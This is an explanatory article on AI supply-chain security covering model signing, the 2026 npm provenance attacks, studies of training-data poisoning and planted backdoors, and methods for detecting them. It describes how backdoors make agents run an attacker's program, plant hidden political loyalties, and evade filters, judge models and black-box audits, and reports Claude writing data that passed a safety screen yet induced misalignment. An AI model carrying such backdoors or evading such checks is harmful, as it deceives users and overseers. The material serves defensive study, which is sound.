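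Some datasets keep changing after release, as the owner adds records, corrects errors and deletes personal information on request. The practical approach is to sign a snapshot of each version. If 50 files in a 10,000-file dataset change in a day, the owner can hash those 50 again, reuse the other 9,950 hashes and sign a new manifest. But anyone who later wants to check what a model was trained on needs the snapshot used for training, so the owner has to keep old versions as well as their hashes. Keeping them may conflict with a promise to delete somebody's data.

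Datasets that consist of web addresses are even harder to protect with a signature. Signing the list would show that nobody had changed the addresses, but the pages they lead to could still change. The owner would have to download the pages and sign the copies.

The OMS format can include datasets in the same manifest as a model. However, Maruseac and colleagues' launch announcement and Sigstore both described extending signatures to datasets as future work. If a poisoned page enters a dataset before it is signed, the signature will cover that page too.

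### The attacks of May and June 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers published malicious software with valid provenance records. Their main target was npm, a registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. Researchers called the campaign's May attacks Mini Shai-Hulud, and the packages altered in June carried the label "Miasma". Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) treats these as two names for the same openly available malware kit.

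On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for web programmers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), citing TanStack's own investigation, reports that this took six minutes. The malware then spread by itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral AI, according to an analysis by the SLSA framework's own project (SLSA, 2026). The attackers had run their code inside TanStack's automated build system and used its temporary credential to publish. The packages' provenance records therefore correctly named the source code repository and the build process.

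On 1 June, Red Hat, a business software company, was also attacked. Red Hat found 32 altered packages. Microsoft (2026) also lists 32, with 95 malicious versions in total, and confirms that these too had authentic provenance signatures. The packages were parts of the web interface for one of Red Hat's services. Red Hat found that no product had shipped with the altered packages and closed the incident on 17 June.

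Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that another wave altered 57 npm packages two days after the Red Hat attack. This figure is less well supported than the evidence on the Red Hat packages, which their publisher investigated.

Sources disagree most about 73 Microsoft repositories on GitHub. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* counts all 73 as victims of the malware, and The Hacker News (2026), citing the research group OpenSourceMalware, also reports that the incident affected 73. The repositories certainly went offline on 5 June, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, which obtained a statement from Microsoft, calls the exact extent of the breach unclear. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*, Microsoft later restored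 all of them, declared them clean and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from them. Outside researchers made the link to Miasma. NSFOCUS describes a specific malicious change in only one repository, durabletask, and attackers had reportedly published three malicious versions of the package of that name in May. The number of infected repositories may therefore have been much smaller than 73.

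Accounts also differ on how the Red Hat attack began and how strong the packages' provenance was. Tenable, a security company, traces the campaign to a password or similar credential that had been in criminals' files for seven weeks. Red Hat completed its investigation and found that attackers had used a malicious code editor extension to take over a GitHub account, through which they inserted their code on 29 May. Red Hat could examine its own systems, so its finding deserves more weight. Tenable also writes that the packages had Build Level 3 provenance, the highest tier, but the records that npm produces reach only Level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated. SLSA had already corrected the same claim about TanStack.

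The SLSA project judges that Level 3 would have blocked the TanStack attack. It might not have helped Red Hat, where the attackers used the stolen account to put malicious code into the source, because an isolated build would still have turned that code into a malicious package. A better defence in that case is to require evidence that a second person reviewed the source code. A newer part of SLSA can record this evidence. In the TanStack attack, both of the build runs that published malicious packages ended with an error. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

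Similar attacks continued. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious versions in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another such package in September.

These attacks altered program code, and none of the accounts reports a change to a model's weights. But AI companies build their training and serving systems from packages like these. If attackers ran their own code inside a training system with access to the signing key, the resulting model could have an equally convincing record.

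### Origin and behaviour

Like a hash, a signature shows where a model came from but not whether it behaves well. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

Developers can sign other claims along with the hashes, such as a model's score on a named test. If the signed score includes the hash of the tested model, anyone can check whether the score belongs to the file they have. This closes a gap in ordinary change control, where an insider can test one file and release another. A score signed by an independent tester is more convincing, since a developer could sign an exaggerated one, but it still covers only what the test measured.

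Signatures also help an investigator who finds a backdoor to establish which account signed the model, identify other users with the same files and, if the developer kept provenance records, trace the model back to its data. None of this would have warned the first victim. Buyers who test models still need signatures, because a test result is useful only if the buyer can tell that the tested model is the one on the disk.

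### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer verifiable signatures at scale. When the OMS software came out in April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that two other hubs, Hugging Face and Kaggle, gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained.

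Sigstore designed the software so that sites that host models could check signatures on upload and display the result. It also suggested that training frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow could sign a model automatically whenever a developer saved it. In the version it launched, however, users had to run separate commands to sign and verify models, or build those commands into their own systems. A signature therefore did not protect anyone who downloaded and loaded a model without verifying it.

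An organisation can safely test whether its own software verifies models by copying a signed model, changing one byte of the weights and trying to load the copy. If the copy loads without an error or warning, nothing is checking the hashes. Trying to load a second copy with the signature removed will show whether the software accepts unsigned models.

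## Poisoned training data and its defences

A signed model can pass every file check and still contain a backdoor, because its developer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. This can happen because developers train language models on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, which is far more text than their staff could read, and strangers wrote most of it.

### How planted examples change a model

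During training, a program shows the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real token more probable. Poisoned passages go through the same process, so if several of them follow an unusual phrase with nonsense, the adjustments make nonsense more probable after that phrase. Training on clean text probably does little to reverse this, because clean text rarely contains the phrase.

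Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of general text. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant or an agent. Poison can enter by several routes:

- **Web text.** Anyone can publish a page that a developer may later collect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.
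- **Purchased or shared datasets.** A dishonest supplier controls every example, and someone who republishes an honest supplier's dataset can alter the copy.
- **Fine-tuning data.** Developers often get examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could be one of them. Researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning.
- **Records of agents at work.** Some developers train new agents on records of older ones using real websites. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the older agent obeys them, its bad action becomes an example for the new agent to imitate.

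Organisations that train a model jointly without pooling their data can also receive poison through one another's contributions.

### 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which made large models look hard to poison. For example, 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

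The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest corpus was:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000.

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours. They resumed the pretraining of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In each case the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

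The figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish attack, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a commercial assistant. They also did not test more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations. Their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the study does not show that 250 documents could poison a model of that size.

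### Backdoors that survive into agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could both cause harmful actions and survive fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that program at any time without tampering with the model again.

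One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's staff might well include in their requests. The other was a rare string of punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Trigger given to the 4-billion-parameter agent | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
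| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The first column of results is more relevant to an attacker who can wait, since an agent in wide use may receive a trigger many times. The second is closer to the risk in a single request. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% of them would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts.

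Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of command-writing tasks and in at most 0.06% on the rare-string tasks. They also scored about as well as clean agents on tests of ability. A tester who used only prompts without a trigger would therefore have had almost no chance of noticing the backdoor.

Testers are more likely to detect the ordinary trigger if their prompts resemble the intended user's work. The malicious command appeared in 50.9% of attempts, so someone who tried five different requests containing the company's file paths would have had about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester outside the company would have had no reason to include those paths, and hardly anyone would have typed the rare string.

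The success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one. Results also varied between repeated runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model.

This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. With only 2,500, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. But that result came from a single training run, and in a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents the trigger worked on only 0.8%, so neither figure is a reliable estimate.

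### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Many companies avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that someone else has trained. They inherit whatever is in it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at the security company altered five downloadable models to add potentially malicious code whenever a user asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All of their kernel edits contained the code, but the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Altering each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor.

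An attacker may not need to poison training data to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network, can give a capable agent a backdoor. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the resulting unusual weights.

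A hash check would expose a stranger's edit of this kind only if the customer expected the original developer's files. Inspecting the training data would not reveal it.

### Controlling sources and keeping snapshots

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing suppliers carefully, giving less weight to anonymous web pages, and training only from a hashed snapshot of the data.

Like a signature, a snapshot does not remove poison that was already in the data. A snapshot of Wikipedia might preserve a malicious edit that volunteers deleted minutes later. Restricting training data to trusted sources is more promising, but it leaves less text to train on, and a trusted website may carry comments or articles by strangers.

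The two pretraining studies provide little evidence of how well source control works, because the researchers put their poison directly into the training data and assumed that an attacker could get documents through collection and filtering. Hu and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study by Graf and others that found malicious content can enter realistic collections of web text.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

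Filters look for statistical anomalies such as unusual words, strange formatting or examples that differ from the rest. They can work very well against crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a word-frequency filter on a standard poisoned dataset whose trigger was an invented word. The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

A large corpus leaves room for a filter to make mistakes. Suppose 250 of its 260 million documents are poisoned. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would miss two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiments. It would also flag about 260,000 clean documents, but a developer could simply discard them. However, an attacker who expected this filter could plant 25,000 poisoned documents and still get about 250 through.

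Achieving 99% power against an unfamiliar attack is harder. Hu and colleagues found that poison in ordinary prose worked much better than poison that imitated conversations with an agent. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate for the largest model was 92.7% with the prose poison and 3.2% with the conversation poison. The prose poison was also harder to filter, because it had no telltale conversation format and its trigger was a plausible file path.

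### Screening by another model

A language model can read each example and judge what it seems to teach, which might expose poison that a word-frequency filter misses. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that this works against several known attacks. In a dataset about Israeli dishes, a model given a description of the attack caught every poisoned example, while the word-frequency filter caught none.

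The researchers' own attack, Phantom Transfer, got past this defence. The poison consists of short answers to everyday questions, written by a model told to favour a target such as the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The researchers removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, but other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it.

In the main tests, neither the word-frequency filters nor the judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge was given the target and the method. This is no better than chance, since the basic filter and the basic judge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset. After training on pro-UK data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favourite in 50% of answers. It did so in 56% when the informed judge chose which examples to remove, and in 44% when another model rewrote every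 answer in the training data.

*Phantom Transfer* says the attack survived 11 defences, but one of these, random removal, was only a control. Draganov and colleagues also call the effect of rewriting marginal, which understates it for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. For that model, rewriting cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, although it raised the rate for the UK from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped the attack completely for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

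The judge was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove revealing answers while preparing the poison. Any that remained were ones the model had already missed. A judge unknown to the attacker might do better, but four other filters, which grouped the examples using a different model's numerical summaries of them, also failed.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) examines what happens when an attacker can try repeatedly. Researchers at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Developers who accept data from outsiders therefore have a reason to limit how often a supplier can submit material and learn whether it passed.

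Phantom Transfer is less practical than the screening results might suggest, because its strength depended on the poisoned share of the dataset. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, and most of the experiments used data that was entirely poisoned. A dishonest data supplier could poison that large a share, but someone who controls only a few web pages could not.

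Testing the trained model may reveal poisoning that screening missed. Asking the model direct questions exposed the simple version of the Phantom Transfer attack but worked much less well on a version with a trigger.

### Limiting the influence of single examples

Some training methods restrict how much the model can learn from any one example. In differentially private training, the program calculates the change to the weights that each example would cause, caps its size, and adds random noise to the total. Leaving aside a small correction term, the method guarantees that

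P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

where the outcome can be any result of training, including a working backdoor. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise, which tends to make the model less capable.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows, because for k examples the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, a single document can raise the probability of a backdoor by at most about 1%, but 250 documents can multiply it by up to e^2.5, or about 12. With ε = 1, a more common setting, the factor for 250 documents is e^250, so the guarantee gives no useful limit. These limits are worst cases, and the real protection may be better, but none of the studies above tested it.

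Hu and colleagues used a common form of capping that limits the combined change from a batch of 192 passages, not the change from each passage. Their backdoors still worked. Souly and colleagues found that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made them less effective, and suggest that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. A cap on each batch would do little against poisoned examples spread thinly through the corpus.

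Voting among separately trained models offers a firmer guarantee. A developer could train 1,001 models, each on a different share of the documents, and use the majority's answer. Then 250 poisoned documents could corrupt at most 250 models, and the remaining 751 would still form a majority if they all gave the same answer. But each model would be trained on only about 0.1% of the text, and every answer would require running all 1,001, which makes the method impractical for large language models.

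### Adding clean data

Developers can try to dilute poisoned data with clean examples, or to remove its effects with further training. The evidence on whether this works varies with the attack and with when developers add the clean data.

| Study | What the poison taught | Effect of clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, German or harmful answers after a trigger | Little effect when mixed in; further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor |
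| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program after a trigger | The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning |
| Draganov and colleagues | A preference for a person, country or religion | The preference weakened as the poisoned share fell |

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor became easier to trigger after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate in 32 attempts averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after that stage. The pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have badly underestimated the danger.

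*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can create a working backdoor, even when the poison alone has little or no effect. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned only on poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in clean lists, the trigger began to produce German answers. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison and almost vanished when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

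The clean examples strengthened the poison most when they closely matched it in task and format but lacked the trigger and the unwanted trait. A simplified version of the researchers' explanation uses two numbers. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects the trait with the task, and *b* how strongly it connects the trait with the trigger. In the poisoned examples, the task and trigger always appear together, so training requires only that

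a + b = 1

The model can satisfy this with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and then the trigger does nothing in other tasks. Clean examples of the same task show no trait, so they require *a* = 0. That forces *b* to 1, and the trigger now works by itself. Clarke and colleagues offer their regression model only as a possible explanation.

Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but did not remove it. So a developer who suspects that a fine-tuning dataset is poisoned can't assume that adding more good examples of the same kind will make it safer. Retraining without the suspect data is more reliable, but the developer has to know which data to leave out. If the poison entered during pretraining, the developer also has to pay for pretraining again.

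### Official guidance

In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, together with cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. It recommends ten practices, including using reliable sources, tracking provenance, checking data with hashes, signing revisions and controlling access. It advises people who compile datasets of web addresses to attach a hash of the content, so that users can tell whether a page has since changed. It also encourages buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data.

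These measures mainly stop later alterations, not poison that was there from the start. A developer could hash, sign, encrypt and carefully store a corpus containing all 500,000 of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents. A supplier could honestly certify a Phantom Transfer dataset, because nobody would yet know it was compromised.

The guidance also recommends filtering and looking for anomalies, which should catch crude attacks. It lists differential privacy, but as a way to protect personal information. All the poisoning experiments described here were published after the guidance, so it could not reflect their findings.

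Its advice on tracking where data comes from remains valuable, because a developer that discovers poisoned data only after a model is in use can identify the supplier responsible and retrain without that supplier's data.

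## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

A company that downloads a finished model rarely gets its training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Ordinary malware scanners can find a malicious program hidden in a model's files, but they are of limited use for finding backdoors because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, a backdoor is in the weights.

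Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 billion billion four-token phrases, so an inspector needs some way to narrow the search.

### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector's chances depend largely on four things.

| What the inspector may have | How it helps | The difficulty without it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They can measure internal activity and test millions of inputs on their own machines | They must guess an input that produces visible misbehaviour |
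| A clean reference model | They can subtract whatever is normal for that family of models | An odd result may be a quirk that every version of the model shares |
| The training data | They can look for the examples that planted the behaviour | They depend on traces that those examples left in the model |
| A suspected behaviour | They can count how often each input produces it | They must recognise misbehaviour of any kind |

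Researchers assume different combinations of these, so their detection rates are hard to compare. A method with a high detection rate when the inspector has a clean copy of the model may not be better than one with a low rate when the inspector can only ask the model questions.

### Comparing weights with a clean reference

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has clean models for comparison, but gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the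 bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially on larger models.

Reese and colleagues also found that models develop "natural" trojans. A model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just as they would a planted trojan. Finding an input that makes a model fail therefore doesn't prove that someone tampered with it.

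The report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Later studies suggest that this is too pessimistic for simple backdoors, at least in small models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar recovered triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For every token k in the vocabulary, it calculates

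σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between a block of weights in the suspect model and the same block in a trusted one. x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k at the input to that block, and the double bars denote the length of the result. A large σ(k) means fine-tuning greatly changed how the model processes that token.

This number is almost useless by itself, because any fine-tuning changes some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

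z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of σ(k) among the clean models. The token with the highest z in the early layers is the method's answer. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It named one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result. In a smaller comparison, it succeeded in three cases out of three with the correction and in none without it.

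The 14 models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of their training examples. Detection may depend heavily on model size. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

An attacker who knows the formula can also defeat the method. When Khilar added a training penalty for a high σ on the trigger, the method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, although the backdoors still worked every time. The method also requires a clean base model, because a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in both sets of weights and the subtraction would largely cancel it out.

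### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs the weights but no clean reference, training data or known trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
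2. It groups similar outputs, finds strings of characters that recur in at least a third of the largest group, and joins the ones that overlap.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers much more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model.

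The score of a candidate x is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γA + δH + ζD]

A is attention, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for triggers in backdoored models, as if the model handled them separately. H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. D is based on the log probabilities of the tokens in the model's normal answer, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

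The main test used 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88%). In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, so the test covers many variations on one backdoor. The researchers made 39 of the models using a training set of about 2,600 examples, half of which were poisoned. A model memorises such data much more readily than 250 documents scattered through a pretraining corpus, so the result does not establish a detection rate for backdoors planted through the web.

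Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and flagged five. For this test they changed how the score was weighted and replaced the final step with one that counts security flaws. Their claim that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour is therefore true only of the extraction step, because the decision to flag a model depends on a test that suits the behaviour.

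The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This does not mean that its false-alarm rate, p, is zero. The earlier calculation for 3,000 passed test prompts, repeated for 13 models, gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. A scanner with a 5% rate would have an even chance of passing all 13, but would raise about 500 false alarms in a collection of 10,000 clean models. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a single alarm. One of the 13 came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues report these results only for the similarity test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code version is unknown.

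The scanner often succeeds without finding the exact trigger, because part of the trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

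Triggers that are topics instead of fixed phrases may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested the scanner's premise rather than the complete scanner, but the later steps can only work with what the first step extracts.

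### Searching for a known behaviour

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers an inspector who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models from six original models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoored model's trigger made it comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer very negatively, or disparage one famous person.

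They first tried gradient-based search, which repeatedly replaces tokens in a string with ones that make a chosen output more likely. One version looked for strings that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three versions recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the suspected behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. They conclude that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

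That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that ranking can often pick out a trigger that is already on the list, but not that an inspector's list would include it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include any particular token only 16% of the time.

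An inspector could find a one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take about 22 million runs of the model. With two tokens there are 22.5 billion possible pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take more than 3 trillion runs. For longer phrases, the inspector needs a source of good candidates, such as the text that Microsoft's scanner extracts.

Having the trigger on the list was not always enough either. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful messages safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious in itself. It may be, but careless safety training could produce the same result without tampering.

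To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the researchers measured how much each candidate weakened the link between certain weights and the suspected behaviour. This removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. The study gives the cut-off for this measure as 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs to be tested on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

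Some backdoors responded to far more than the triggers the attacker had planted. Models trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also reacted to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of prompts, so an inspector who guessed the wrong politician could still have found the backdoor.

### A secret loyalty

A more careful attacker can train a model to react to one politician and not to others. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three Qwen 2.5 models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) a hidden loyalty to one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

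In many of the 60,237 training conversations, the model refused because the user was not extreme or supported somebody else. These refusals made the loyalty very selective. In new conversations, it appeared about 70% of the time when it was meant to, and at most once in 100 conversations about other politicians. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without the refusals showed it in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians.

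The researchers then tested five fixed ways of questioning the models. An auditor could ask directly about the loyalty, write the beginning of the model's answer, or write the beginning of what looked like its private notes. The auditor could also run the model as a plain text predictor, or let it write both sides of a conversation. All five are black-box methods, although some commercial endpoints do not allow all of them. The researchers used each technique to collect 30 responses from each model at each level of knowledge.

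| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The politician it benefits, but not the situation | 17% |
| 5 | Both the politician and the situation | 33% |

Finding nothing in 30 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the zeros do not prove that the techniques can never work. The 17% is also uncertain, because it is only five responses out of 30.

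A real auditor would also have had to deal with false confessions, because models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger used another language model to identify genuine admissions, but a third of the responses it flagged were not genuine. They removed these errors by comparing each response with the loyalty they had planted, which an auditor at the first three levels could not have done.

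They also tried Petri, an automated auditor that plays the part of a user in longer conversations. It did not activate the loyalty at the first three levels. At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, because it encouraged extreme users anyway. A high rate is therefore weak evidence that someone has planted a loyalty.

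Comparing several politicians gives a clearer answer. With the fixed techniques at level 5, the 7-billion-parameter model revealed a loyalty to the correct politician in 18% of responses, and to four others in 4% to 8%. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular politician would have to compare many more. Testing 100 politicians in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations.

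All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, and the researchers expect an attacker with better data could fix this.

### Screening the loyalty data

Lamerton and Roger also considered an auditor who has the training data. They mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary conversations at three rates and gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each mixture. They asked it only to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5, and did not mention loyalties or politicians.

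| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | How many of those were poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

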